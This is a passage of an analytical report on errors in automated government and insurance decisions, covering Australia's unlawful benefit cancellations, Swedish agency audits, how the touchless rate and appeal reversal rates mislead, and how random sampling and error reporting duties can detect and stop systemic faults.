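| 4 December 2024 | The Secretary informs the Ombudsman |
| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary tells a Senate committee that 964 people may be affected |

DEWR said it had spent the ten months consulting advisers, holding meetings and considering the draft. On its web page, DEWR says the problem "became clear" in July 2024, so it seems to date the problem from when it was sure of it. The Ombudsman accepted that some events had slowed the work, and he did not say that DEWR should have stopped at the first warning. But he thought the March draft gave DEWR enough to act on, and that by carrying on it had passed the risk to job seekers.

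Pausing the cancellations would have cost little. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning. Continuing to pay those people for four weeks, at roughly A$1,440 each, would have cost about A$500,000. DEWR may have worried that a pause would weaken the incentive to attend appointments, but it could have kept the smaller penalties.

The department paused the cancellations in July without announcing it publicly. It mentioned the pause on 28 November, in a note in its compliance statistics. The next day the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare organisation, wrote to the employment minister about what the department had told it. ACOSS (2024) pointed out that if the cancellations proved unlawful, it would be the third time in recent years that the government had acted illegally against people on social security. In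 February 2025, Services Australia was still warning people that their next failure could end their payments.

### Other cancellations

The July pause covered only one section of the law. Another 45 people then lost their payments automatically under a different section, which applies to people who do not "reconnect" within four weeks of a suspension, for example by contacting their employment services provider. DEWR paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024, after discovering that the software counted the four weeks from the wrong notice. This gave people two days less than the law allowed, according to the Ombudsman's timeline.

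This simple error in a date had existed since December 2020 and may have affected far more people than the missing discretion. The Ombudsman's second report cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of people with illegally cancelled payments at more than 300,000.

The failure to consider people's circumstances also extended beyond the 964. In March 2025 DEWR paused penalties for people who had left a job voluntarily or lost it through misconduct, because it doubted the decisions were valid. It has identified 8,659 such cases since April 2022, involving 8,546 people. It also paused the one- and two-week reductions in the Penalty Zone.

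### Who gets the money back

DEWR first contacted the 964 people in June 2025, more than three years after the earliest cancellations. By 1 December it had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), which reports these figures, found this approach neither fair nor reasonable.

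DEWR paid only those who, in its view, would have kept their benefits if an official had used the discretion properly. It argued that the government's scheme for compensating people harmed by faulty administration required it to assess each person's loss individually. This is a common test for compensation, but applying it here meant reconstructing a judgement that nobody had made at the time. People whom DEWR refused had to supply evidence about their lives up to three years earlier. Anyone with further losses, such as a late fee on the rent, had to file a separate claim. DEWR's letters did not give the date of, or reason for, the original cancellation, and even those approving compensation left out the amount.

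The results also show that the discretion mattered. If DEWR applied its test as described, about two thirds of the cancellations would not have happened under the law as Parliament wrote it.

Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46 percent of those affected by the cancellations but 16 percent of the people using the employment service. The software treated everyone who reached a third failure alike, so the disparity must come mainly from who reached that point. Employment services providers, the outside organisations that set tasks and record demerits, strongly influence who does, and the Ombudsman found that reviewers overturned many of their decisions.

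DEWR has since begun a wider compensation process for the other cancellations, using a different method. From October 2026 it is inviting people to claim, and they can include additional losses from the start. According to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a written statement will usually be enough evidence to claim the missing benefits, and extra financial losses of up to A$250 need little proof. Because people have to apply, someone who has moved or ignores the email may get nothing. The process covers reconnection cancellations from December 2020 and cancellations for refusing or losing a job from April 2022, both up to the end of 2025.

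### What restarted in October 2026

Deloitte, which DEWR hired to examine the software, reported in 2025 that it could not give assurance about the system's decisions. The government set aside A$44 million that December for repairs and for "human decision-makers". In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised that these decision-makers would consider matters such as the risk of homelessness and family violence before reducing or cancelling a payment.

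On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed decisions to cancel payments when people miss the four-week reconnection deadline and to suspend payments when people refuse suitable work. Before resuming cancellations, it corrected the date calculation and rewrote the notices to explain what a person must do and by when, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*.

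Cancellations for persistent failures, which affected the 964, remain on hold, as do Penalty Zone reductions and cancellations for refusing or losing a job. Simon Duggan, the department's Secretary, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* in August 2026 that he expected these to return in the first quarter of 2027, once the safeguards were in place. He had earlier told a Senate committee that the longer timetable reflected the "greater complexity" of making these parts lawful, Shepparton News reports. Restoring discretion takes more work than correcting a date in the software, because the department has to train officials, change its procedures and give officials a real chance to decide against a penalty.

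In 2022 Parliament had also ordered a Digital Protections Framework, a general safeguard covering matters such as fairness, privacy and freedom from bias. DEWR drafted the framework but put it aside after the royal commission's report, saying it wanted to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have adopted the framework and revised it later. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October.

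The new decision-makers will also need better information. In interviews that the Commonwealth Ombudsman observed, the providers' records seemed minimal and generic, and the result depended heavily on how well people could explain their circumstances to an official they had never met. In the third quarter of 2024, 61 percent of Services Australia's findings that people were incapable of meeting their requirements were based on information the person had only just disclosed.

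## What the touchless rate measures

The touchless rate is the number of cases completed without manual intervention divided by the number of all cases completed. It does not measure whether the decisions were right. Officials had looked at all 985 of Australia's unlawful payment cancellations, so the touchless rate for those cases was zero, and it would still have been zero if every cancellation had been lawful. The rate depends on what an organisation counts as a case, a completion and an intervention.

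### One month of claims, counted seven ways

Suppose a health insurer receives 10,000 claims in a month. Its system returns 500 to the clinics because the files are incomplete. Of the other 9,500, it pays 6,600 and denies 1,000 without anyone looking at them. Staff decide the remaining 1,900 and pay 1,400 of those. Over the next few months, staff reopen and correct 380 of the automatic payments.

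| How the insurer counts | Calculation | Touchless rate |
|---|---|---|
| All decided claims, including automatic denials | 7,600 ÷ 9,500 | 80.0% |
| Returned claims count as cases but not as touchless | 7,600 ÷ 10,000 | 76.0% |
| Returned claims count as touchless | 8,100 ÷ 10,000 | 81.0% |
| Claims that staff later corrected no longer count as touchless | 7,220 ÷ 9,500 | 76.0% |
| Each reopened claim counts as an extra, manual case | 7,600 ÷ 9,880 | 76.9% |
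| Automatic denials do not count as touchless | 6,600 ÷ 9,500 | 69.5% |
| Only paid claims count at all | 6,600 ÷ 8,000 | 82.5% |

OpsDog counts automatic denials but tells insurers to leave out claims that later needed manual correction, which gives this insurer a rate of 76 percent. *Straight-Through Processing Rate*, a page by the software vendor Lorikeet, defines the rate as the share of claims "received, processed, and paid" without human intervention. Denials don't count under that definition, and the same insurer's rate is 69.5 percent.

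OpsDog's rule about corrections is sensible, but it removes only the mistakes someone has found. If the insurer searched less thoroughly and found 95 wrong payments instead of 380, its touchless rate would rise from 76 to 79 percent.

The touchless rate can leave out human work that has moved to another organization or an earlier step. When a clinic employee completes a returned claim and sends it again, the insurer's system may pay it automatically. The insurer then counts the claim as touchless, although a person repaired it. OpsDog also advises insurers to require advance approval as often as possible to streamline claims. This could raise the touchless rate for claims while giving doctors more requests to write and reviewers more requests to read.

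It can also be hard to say what an intervention is. Lorikeet asks whether to count a supervisor's approval, or a customer's enquiry that doesn't change the outcome. In Sweden, when a system stops a case, a caseworker may fix the problem and put the case back, and the system then decides it. In *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), the full report of the audit mentioned at the start, the Swedish audit office (Riksrevisionen) calls the result an automated decision, even though a caseworker had to work on the case.

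IBM's *What is straight-through processing?* uses the term for the percentage of the process that runs automatically, which is also what TRICARE's estimate measures. If software does nine of ten steps and a person does the tenth in every case, this measure is 90 percent but the touchless rate is zero.

Even under a single definition, the rate can depend on how it is averaged. In 2019, the 13 Swedish agencies fully automated 121 million decisions. That was 82 percent of their 148 million decisions, or 88 percent of the 137 million handled by processes that could decide automatically. But Riksrevisionen gives an average of 69 percent across the 112 processes. Some processes automated less than 20 percent of their decisions and others automated all of them, and a simple average gives a small process as much weight as a large one.

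Riksrevisionen also says the 69 percent means that caseworkers decide just under a third of all cases. This seems to be a mistake, because by its own totals people make only about 12 percent of the decisions in those processes.

### More touchless claims, more errors

Suppose an insurer decides a million claims a year. Its system handles 80 percent without human intervention and gets 1 percent of them wrong. Staff handle the rest, which are harder, and get 4 percent wrong. The insurer then loosens its checks so that the system also decides 100,000 of the harder claims, and it gets 10 percent of those wrong.

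| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Touchless claims | 800,000 | 900,000 |
| Errors in touchless claims | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| Manual claims | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors in manual claims | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| All errors | 16,000 | 22,000 |
| Touchless rate | 80% | 90% |

The touchless rate has improved by ten points, and the insurer makes 6,000 more mistakes.

A manager who compared the system's overall error rate with the staff's could easily miss this. Most touchless claims are easy, so the system still looks twice as accurate after the change, with errors in 2 percent of its claims against 4 percent of manual ones. It is more useful to compare results on the 100,000 claims that moved, where the system makes 10,000 errors and staff made 4,000. If the system had got only 3 percent of those claims wrong, the insurer's total errors would have fallen to 15,000, and the touchless rate would still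 have risen to 90 percent.

The rate does show that staff have 100,000 fewer claims to review. At the costs per claim that the American insurers' association reported, this saves about $300,000, or $50 for each extra error. That might be worthwhile if the errors are overpayments of $10, but it is not if they are refusals to pay for $600 scans.

In a commercial example of this trade-off, the document-processing vendor Parascript reports that its software could classify 85 percent of a client's documents without manual work. After an adjustment to meet the client's 3.5 percent error limit, it classified 70 percent automatically, with 2 percent wrong. The client presumably preferred the lower touchless rate.

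OpsDog's page on the touchless rate marks it "Higher is Better". But Gartner's *Automation Outcomes, Not Just Automation Rates* warns that managers who pursue this one number can be misled, because it doesn't measure the business results of automation.

### What appeals leave out

UnitedHealth's reversed denials could not show how often its denials were wrong, even if the reviewers made no mistakes. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 2,000 of them wrongly, and that 100 of the people wrongly denied and 20 of the people rightly denied appeal. Reviewers who decide every appeal correctly will reverse 100 of the 120 appealed denials, or 83%, although only 20% of all the denials were wrong.

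reversal rate = 100 ÷ 120 = 83%

true error rate = 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20%

errors that appeals reveal, as a share of denials = 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1%

The reversal rate alone makes the insurer seem wrong about four times as often as it is, while dividing successful appeals by all denials makes it seem almost always right. Both figures are correct and the appeals process is perfect, but 1,900 people still have wrong denials.

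The reversal rate can also fall while the insurer corrects more of its errors. Suppose the insurer starts sending a simple appeal form with each denial, and 1,000 wrongly denied people and 1,000 correctly denied people now appeal. The reversal rate falls from 83 to 50 percent. The insurer makes as many errors as before but corrects ten times as many of them.

The insurer can't estimate the true error rate from appeals alone, because it would need to know how likely people are to appeal wrong denials and how likely they are to appeal correct ones. To learn that, it would have to examine some of the denials that nobody appealed, and then it could estimate the error rate directly. The insurer also learns almost nothing about wrong approvals from appeals, because few people appeal against being paid.

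A review that an agency starts itself can have a similar problem. Michigan's 93 percent error figure, for instance, came from a first batch of fraud findings that the agency had not chosen at random.

### Faster decisions, few checks in Sweden

The Swedish audit has unusually good evidence on what a rising touchless rate saves. In January 2014, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency automated decisions on parental benefit, which pays parents who stay home with a child. The share of decisions it fully automated rose from 28 percent that year to 56 percent in 2019.

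The number of decisions in which staff took part fell by only 22 percent, from about 1.9 million to 1.5 million, because the total number of decisions grew from 2.6 million to 3.3 million. The number of caseworkers fell by 19 percent, about as much as one would expect from that drop. Administrative costs were 23 percent lower in 2019 than in 2013, the year before automation.

Parents also got answers sooner. The share who had a decision within 30 days rose from 88 percent in 2013 to 94 percent in 2014. In 2019 a fully automated decision took 3.1 days on average, compared with 8.3 days for all decisions. More parents were also applying online, which speeds up handling even without automated decisions.

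Savings elsewhere were harder to attribute to automation. The Tax Agency halved its costs for personal tax returns between 2012 and 2019, but it had probably automated the processing of those returns in the 1980s. The saving came partly from moving resources to company returns and partly from changes in how the agency recorded its costs.

The auditors thought some manual steps were not worth keeping. The Transport Agency, for example, sent some learner's permit applications to a caseworker because of medical conditions that are no reason to refuse a permit. The auditors recommended that the agency consider automating more permits. In cases like these, a higher touchless rate might do no harm.

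Their main criticism was what the Swedish National Audit Office called "far too limited follow-up" of whether automated decisions were correct. Each agency relied mainly on software tests and left many automated decisions out of its other checks:

- The Social Insurance Agency dropped automated decisions from its regular check of payments after June 2020, to concentrate on mistakes by staff. It planned targeted checks to replace this, but had not introduced them for parental benefit by October.
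- The Tax Agency's random sample for measuring tax errors left out returns that people had approved without changes. Its quality reviews covered only manual work.
- The Transport Agency stopped sampling fully automated permits in 2018 because the samples had never turned up an error.

The agencies said they had found no programming errors in these three processes. But software tests can't find a wrong payment that results from a wrong answer on the form. In 2016 the Social Insurance Agency checked 1,000 randomly chosen parental benefit cases and found that 10 percent contained an error, affecting 2 percent of the days it had paid for. Applicants made the errors, some deliberately and some by accident. A known risk was that parents would claim the benefit for days when they were at work.

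Riksrevisionen doesn't split this result between automatic and manual decisions, so it isn't evidence that the software did worse than caseworkers, who may have missed the same errors. Caseworkers were supposed to deal only with the problem the system had flagged. If they suspected another one, they had to leave it and trust the system to stop the case again, so a case could be handled manually without anyone reviewing all of it.

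In its annual quality analysis of parental benefit, the agency judged the automated process to be good, although the follow-up behind the analysis did not include automated decisions. In September 2019 the agency began checking another 10,000 random cases to help it decide which cases to send for manual review in future. It expected to finish in April 2020 but had still not finished that October.

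Ten of the 13 agencies in the survey said they checked a random sample of decisions they had already made. Twelve had found wrong decisions in their automated processes. Agencies most often found them through their own follow-up, but nearly as many said they learned of them from members of the public or caseworkers.

### After the audit

The auditors asked the Swedish government to have its digital agency develop guidance on automated decisions. The government declined to give the agency a special assignment, according to Konstitutionsutskottet's *Riksrevisionens rapport om automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2021), a report by parliament's constitution committee. The government thought the digital agency could best judge what help to offer, and that the other agencies knew their own work well enough to develop it independently.

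It noted that the three audited agencies were already working on many of the problems and said it would follow up through its ordinary oversight. It then declared the audit closed. In April 2021 the committee said it assumed the government would keep monitoring the issue, and proposed that parliament file the matter.

Maria Malmer Stenergard, a member of parliament, had meanwhile asked the social insurance minister how the government would make sure the Social Insurance Agency followed the recommendations. The minister stressed in the reply, Socialdepartementet's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och beivrande av fusk*, that correct payments were very important to the government.

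The Social Insurance Agency later returned to the question. In 2023 it published a study of wrong parental benefit payments, which Enqvist (2024) cites in an article on automated decisions and the law.

Riksrevisionen (2025) followed up 27 audits from April 2020 to March 2021, the period in which this one appeared. The agencies had acted on 87 percent of their recommendations and the government on 60 percent of its own, yet in nearly half the cases the auditors could not conclude that the original problem had gone away. These figures cover all the audits and may not describe the three agencies here. In a separate audit of agencies' digital projects, Riksrevisionen (2025) found that the digital agency's general support had little effect on the projects, so the government's decision to leave the guidance to that agency seems optimistic.

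### Deciding a sample again

Lorikeet advises insurers to report the touchless rate alongside measures of accuracy. The most direct way to measure accuracy is to draw a random sample of finished cases, including touchless ones, and have independent reviewers decide them again. Medicare's improper payment rate comes from a similar sample.

The reviewers should not see the original decision until they have made their own, or they may just agree with it. They should also check each case against the law or the contract, because Australia's testers relied on outdated business rules and passed the unlawful cancellations. They may need evidence the system never had. For example, to find out whether a Swedish parent was at work on a day she claimed for, someone probably has to ask her employer.

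A fairly small sample can measure a common error well. If *p* is the share of sampled cases that are wrong and *n* is the size of the sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The Social Insurance Agency found 10 percent in 1,000 cases. The margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, so the true figure was probably between 8 and 12 percent.

Rare errors are harder to measure. Suppose the Transport Agency had sampled 300 automated permits and found nothing wrong. If 1 percent of all such permits were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The agency could be fairly confident that its error rate was below 1 percent, but no more than that. It made about 198,000 automated permit decisions in 2019, so almost 2,000 of them could still have been wrong. Finding no errors may have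 justified taking smaller samples, but it was a poor reason to stop sampling. A later change to the program could introduce a fault that earlier samples could not have revealed.

An organisation can sample touchless and manual cases separately, but it then has to weight the results. Take the insurer with a 90 percent touchless rate, and suppose reviewers find 20 errors in 1,000 touchless claims and 40 in 1,000 manual ones. A simple average gives 3 percent. The correct estimate is

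0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4% = 2.2%

or 22,000 errors in a million claims, as in the table. Reviewing those 2,000 claims would use up only 2 percent of the reviews that the insurer saved by loosening its checks, if each took about as long.

A general sample can still miss a systemic error that affects few people. An error in one in every 2,000 claims would produce 500 wrong decisions in a million, and a random sample of 1,000 claims would contain none of them about 61 percent of the time. The insurer could improve its chances of catching such errors by drawing extra cases from each type of claim and from any rule that has recently changed.

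### Which way the error went, and how far

In a single error rate, a $10 overpayment counts the same as a wrongly refused operation. Two separate rates are more useful: wrong approvals as a share of all approvals, and wrong denials as a share of all denials. In the appeals example, 2,000 of the 10,000 denials, or 20 percent, were wrong. If the insurer had also approved 90,000 claims, all correctly, its overall error rate would be only 2 percent.

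The amounts overpaid and underpaid also need separate totals. If a benefits agency pays one family €200 too much and another €200 too little, its total spending is correct even though both payments are wrong.

In the Swedish result, errors affected 10 percent of cases but only 2 percent of days, so the number of errors can be a poor guide to their size. Money is not always a good measure of severity either. Two job seekers may lose the same amount in four weeks without benefits, but one may have savings and the other may lose her home.

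The difference between wrong approvals and wrong refusals matters especially where software makes only one kind of decision. Sweden's parental benefit system can't refuse an application in full or in part, so only a person can wrongly refuse one. An agency that added automatic refusals would raise its touchless rate, but its software could then harm applicants by wrongly refusing them, even though the overall error rate might hardly change.

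### Corrections within 90 days

Sampling takes time, so an organisation also needs something it can watch every month. One option is to count how many decisions it soon has to change:

90-day rework rate = decisions from one month corrected within 90 days ÷ all decisions made that month

The fixed period makes the months comparable. Without it, a report written in December would make January's decisions look worse than November's only because people had had ten more months to find mistakes in them. The fixed period also means the organisation must wait until the 90 days are over to publish a month's figure.

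Like OpsDog's version of the touchless rate, this measure counts only errors that someone has found. It may rise because the software has got worse or because staff are checking more carefully, and a low figure may mean that nobody is checking. It is mainly useful as a warning that a rule needs review, for example when corrections normally affect 1 percent of decisions but suddenly affect 6 percent of those made under one rule.

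Securities firms can detect errors more easily than benefits agencies, because a trade that fails to settle shows up on its due date even if no one is looking for it. Benefits agencies have no equivalent date when a wrong decision comes to light. A family that wrongly loses €50 a month may never ask why, and the agency will then count their case as touchless, unappealed and free of rework.

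## How long errors ran and who found them

The harm from a systemic error depends on three periods. The detection lag runs from the first wrong decision until someone recognises the error as systemic. The stopping lag runs from then until the organisation halts the decisions. Repair time is how long the organisation then takes to correct the old cases and compensate people.

The first two periods determine how many people the error reaches:

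people harmed = cases per day × share affected × days until stopped

Equifax sent out wrong credit scores for three weeks, affecting several hundred thousand people or more. Australia unlawfully cancelled payments for 27 months, but it made little more than one cancellation a day, so 964 people were affected. If the cancellations were evenly spread, about 350 came after outside lawyers had raised the problem, and those could have been avoided even if the problem had been found no sooner.

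Taking longer to repair an error can harm each affected person more, even though it doesn't increase the number of people affected. Someone who waits three years for four weeks of benefits may have lost her home in the meantime.

### Sweden's missing letters

In Sweden, people in certain unemployment programmes must report every month what they have done to find work. If the Public Employment Service has no report on file by the deadline, its computer notifies the unit that decides on penalties, which range from a warning to a 45-day suspension of benefits. In 2015 the unit began deciding many of these cases automatically, in batches. Staff took over in some situations, such as when the jobseeker sent in new information, according to *Arbetsförmedlingens automatiska beslut om sanktioner* (2020), a report by IAF, the inspectorate that supervises unemployment insurance.

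In 2018 officials noticed that the system was not generating some of the letters they expected. They reviewed it and found that 10 to 15 percent of its decisions were probably wrong, the broadcaster SVT later reported. *Sweden*, an article by Wills for the research group AlgorithmWatch, says the system had made 500,000 decisions on warnings and other penalties. If the same error rate applied to all of them, between 50,000 and 75,000 were wrong. But it was unclear when the problem had started, so the rate may have been lower in the early years.

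The agency blamed faults in its software, disruptions on its website and poor handling of paper reports. A caseworker who received a paper report had to both scan it into an archive and register it in the reporting system. If she only scanned it, the computer treated the report as missing even though the agency had it.

The parliamentary ombudsman (JO) warned the agency about paper reports 20 months before it stopped the automatic decisions. A man in Stockholm had posted his reports on time in 2015 and 2016, but staff registered two of them 14 and 28 days late. Each time, the computer notified the penalties unit, which wrote to him that it was considering a penalty, apparently without checking. JO's *Kritik mot Arbetsförmedlingen för att myndigheten upprepade gånger meddelat en arbetssökande* (2017) found that late registration was not unusual. The ombudsman wanted either the unit to check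 the automatic notices before writing to anyone, or caseworkers to approve each notice first.

In 2018 much the same thing happened to a man in Norrköping. His office scanned his reports without registering them, and the agency provisionally suspended his benefits twice. JO criticised the agency again in September 2020, in a decision with the same title as the first.

The Norrköping case also suggests that the agency ended automated decisions in stages. According to IAF, it halted automatic penalties in October 2018, but one of the man's suspensions concerned a report he submitted that November. The agency told JO that it had ended automated provisional suspensions on 23 January 2019, so the October halt may have covered only final decisions.

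The agency did not tell the public or the inspectorate about the problem. Inspectors learned of it when they visited the penalties unit in January 2019, and SVT reported it in February. By then the agency had begun correcting wrong decisions. It promised to correct everyone's case, "provided they are in contact with the Employment Service", but this did little to help people who did not know their penalty was a mistake.

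Automatic penalties resumed in May 2019. The system now checked for a scanned report, and it rechecked that the person was still in the programme before making a final decision. Staff also began deciding 300 to 500 cases a month by hand to look for faults. In December's batch, they found problems in 3 percent of 304 cases.

The agency later won an international award for another automated system, which reviews activity reports based on risk. The agency needed 116 full-time staff for manual reviews in 2020 instead of 163, according to WAPES's *Arbetsförmedlingen receives best practice award from the International Social Security Association* (2022). These figures don't measure how often the reviews were right.

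### Nine errors compared

In the table below, "first recognised" means someone had identified the problem, even if the organisation had not accepted it. The table leaves out Cigna, UnitedHealth, Indiana and Arkansas because those disputes concerned a whole procedure rather than a single fault with a starting date.

| Error | First wrong decision | First recognised | Stopped | Affected | Who found it |
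|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo, attorneys' fees | March 2010 | By October 2015 | April 2018 | About 870 customers | The bank |
| Equifax, credit scores | March 2022 | Not disclosed | April 2022 | Several hundred thousand people or more | Not disclosed |
| Bank of America, fraud filter | September 2020 | Before launch, in the regulator's view | June 2021 | About 188,000 reports | The bank, then customers |
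| Michigan, fraud findings | October 2013 | By summer 2014 | August 2015 | About 44,000 reversed findings | Appeal judges |
| Tennessee, missing disability markers | 2019 | June 2019 | April 2023 | Unknown | A patient's lawyers |
| Medicaid, household error | 2014 in some states | Summer 2023 | From September 2023 | About 420,000 people | Federal technology team |
| Australia, Robodebt | 2015 | Late 2014 | November 2019 | About 433,000 people | Government lawyers, then a tribunal |
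| Australia, cancellations | April 2022 | September 2023 | July 2024 | 964 people | Outside lawyers |
| Sweden, jobseeker penalties | 2015 or later | 2018 | October 2018 | Perhaps 50,000 to 75,000 decisions | Staff |

Errors took longer to detect than to stop at Wells Fargo, in the Medicaid case and in the Australian cancellations. With Robodebt and Bank of America's filter, there was no detection lag because someone had seen the problem before the first wrong decision, but the organisations went ahead anyway. In Michigan and Tennessee, judges and lawyers saw the problem within months, but Michigan took about another year to stop and Tennessee almost four years.

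These results depend on who must recognize an error before it counts as detected. If Michigan's detection lag ended only when the agency accepted that its system was at fault, most of the stopping lag would become detection lag. Companies' own figures tend to measure detection this way, by when the company itself recognized the problem. In a 2018 review of 12 Australian financial groups, the regulator, ASIC, found that they took an average of 1,517 days to identify a significant breach of their legal duties.

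They then took 28 days to begin an investigation, 128 more to report the breach and 226 more to start compensating customers, according to SBS's *Tardy bank breach reports costs consumers*. About 80 percent of the 1,899 days therefore passed before the company identified the breach. Customers or branch employees may have noticed some breaches much earlier. The review covered breaches of all kinds, not just automated decisions.

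The breaches cost 4.96 million customers A$497.2 million, or about A$100 each, which is too little for most people to sue over. Preliminary figures from the review, reported by Money Management, suggest that companies began changing their systems an average of 18 days after an investigation ended, but took 217 days to compensate customers.

### Who notices and who can stop it

Securities firms often find errors within a day because both sides of a trade keep a record. If a fund manager's record disagrees with the broker's, the trade stops until someone resolves the difference. The people in the benefits cases often had records too. The man in Stockholm knew when he had posted his reports, and many of the people Michigan accused could have produced payslips. But when a jobseeker's record disagrees with the agency's, the agency may stop her benefits while she argues.

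Staff are good at noticing when a system does something they don't expect. Swedish officials noticed the missing letters, and Bank of America noticed that its filter was not freezing the accounts it had flagged. Staff find it much harder to notice an error when the system does what they expect, because a warning letter sent by mistake, for example, looks like any other warning letter.

Outside technologists found the Medicaid household error, and outside lawyers found Australia's unlawful cancellations. Staff had taken both for normal practice. The discoveries were partly luck, since the technologists were trying to raise renewal rates and the lawyers were advising on something else. The federal Medicaid agency took up the technologists' finding, wrote to every state within weeks and could withhold money, while the Australian lawyers could only advise their client.

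Appeals and complaints gave early warnings in Michigan, Stockholm and the Robodebt tribunal, but each decision corrected one person's case. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food benefits in the United States, argues that continuous monitoring protects people more systematically than correcting individual cases afterwards. It discusses a lawsuit over applicants who missed a required interview because the agency's system did not let them arrange and complete one in time. An appeal might restore one applicant's benefits without helping the next applicant get an interview.

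A court can order an agency to stop, though the agency may avoid a ruling by dropping the individual case, as Australia did with Madeleine Masterton's debt. It also helps if the people suing can see how the system works. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examines 30 disputes over government benefits and records whether the challengers got access to the evidence. It lists full access and success for Robodebt, the Michigan compensation case and Arkansas. For Indiana it records no access and a failed challenge, although the plaintiffs there won clearer notices. But Californians locked out of their unemployment benefits got the lockout reversed without access to the evidence, so access isn't always necessary.

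In these cases, journalists and auditors mostly got involved after someone inside the organization already knew about the errors. SVT reported a problem that the Swedish agency had found months before, and Michigan's audit came out six months after the agency turned off automatic fraud findings. Journalists and auditors did more to get errors corrected than to find them. When the 93 percent figure became public in Michigan, for example, a congressman called for a review of every case.

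### What a sample can find

Suppose a fault affects one case in a thousand, and an agency checks 500 random cases every month. The chance that a month's sample includes at least one affected case is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

An affected case would take about two and a half months to turn up on average, and the chance that none would appear in six months is only 5 percent. That is fast compared with most of the errors in the table. The chance of two affected cases in the same month is only 9 percent, so a reviewer who finds one wrong decision may take it for an isolated mistake. The agency should look for the cause of the first one and not wait for a pattern.

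The calculation assumes that the reviewer can recognise a wrong decision. If she applies the same wrong rule as the program, the chance of discovery is zero even if she checks every affected case, because she will approve them all. The quality checks on Australia's cancellations failed in this way. Running the program again would not reveal the error either, because a rule-based system always gives the same output for the same input (Enqvist 2023, *Striking the Balance*).

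A reviewer can also miss an error because she has the same incomplete data as the program. The Swedish inspectorate drew a random sample of 376 from a batch of 4,956 automatic penalties and found that eight, about 2 percent, had no basis in the rules. That implies between 35 and 174 such penalties in the whole batch. All eight people had used up their 450 days of benefits, after which they could no longer be penalised. The Social Insurance Agency held this information but did not automatically send it to the employment service, so the inspectors asked for it. A reviewer who checked only the employment service's files could easily have approved all eight penalties.

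In eight other cases, the jobseeker had phoned with information that might have mattered, such as an illness, but it never reached the penalties unit. IAF still concluded that the automatic handling worked well overall.

Reviewers miss errors even when they have everything they need to find them. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) describes an experiment in which people found 56 percent of the errors in spreadsheets. At that rate, two reviewers would together find about 81 percent, but only if each missed errors independently of the other.

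Auditing software did far worse, flagging five errors in 970 chances. It caught 1.88 percent of errors in carrying out a plan, such as typing mistakes, but only 0.25 percent of errors in the plan itself. Newer tools may well do better, but errors in the plan are still hard to find automatically because the spreadsheet does what its author intended.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a way to avoid sampling. After a caseworker's preliminary decision on food benefits, a large language model would check every case and point staff to possible errors. A fault that affects one case in a thousand could then no longer go unchecked because it fell outside the sample. But the model would compare each case with the state's written instructions to caseworkers, so if those instructions misstated the law, it would repeat the mistake in every case. It also can't detect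 income that an applicant left out of her documents.

### Why errors last

The simplest explanation, that people can't see the rule that harmed them, fits only some of these cases. At Wells Fargo, the inflated fee appeared on no bill, and at Equifax, the credit reports were accurate. But the two Swedish jobseekers knew they had filed their reports, and they told the agency so.

Few people appeal, but appeals exposed Michigan's problem in less than a year. Even a few appeals are enough to expose a problem if someone compares them.

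Another explanation is that a wrong denial costs the organisation nothing. Bank of America is a good test because its filter caused problems for both the bank and its customers during the same months. The bank noticed in about ten weeks that it was failing to freeze flagged accounts, which exposed it to fraud, but it took more than eight months to stop rejecting customers' reports based on the filter alone. However, Michigan's software also set many penalties too low, at the state's expense, and that error persisted too. Losing money gives an organisation a reason to look for errors, but it still has to check the right thing to find them.

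The errors probably went undetected for so long because no one compared the program with the law. States made the household error for up to nine years, believing they were following the rules, and DEWR, the Australian department responsible for the cancellations, tested its software only against outdated business rules.

This can't explain Robodebt, because government lawyers had compared the plan with the law and warned that it might be unlawful. As in most cases where an error continued long after it was found, the people who understood the problem had to rely on others to stop the system, and those others had reasons to continue. DEWR, for example, wanted firmer legal advice, and Tennessee put other changes first. Sometimes a repair is delayed only because other work is scheduled ahead of it, as when DEWR took more than three years to fix the fault that kept people in the Penalty Zone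 too long.

### Duties to report

A law that requires organisations to report errors can get them to stop an error sooner once they have found it. It may do little to help them find errors, because the deadline usually runs from the moment the organisation knows. When the Australian regulator ASIC carried out its review, financial firms had ten days to report a significant breach, and they missed that deadline for one breach in seven, according to Bloomberg's *Regulator Slams Australia Banks for Delays in Reporting Breaches*. A firm could meet the deadline even if it had taken four years to notice the breach.

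Since October 2021, firms have had 30 days to report a breach. The period starts when a firm first knows there are reasonable grounds to believe a breach has occurred, or is reckless about whether there are. The recklessness test makes it riskier for a firm to avoid finding out. Firms must also report long investigations, even those that find no breach.

In June 2026 a court imposed the first penalty for failing to report such investigations, A$10.3 million against the pension fund trustee Mercer Superannuation, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Imposes $10.3 Million Penalty On Mercer Superannuation* (2026). For 13 months Mercer had treated an investigation as starting only when a formal panel reviewed it, not when staff began gathering facts, which postponed the reporting deadline. DEWR similarly gave a late date for when it knew about its unlawful cancellations, saying that the problem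 "became clear" ten months after the lawyers raised it.

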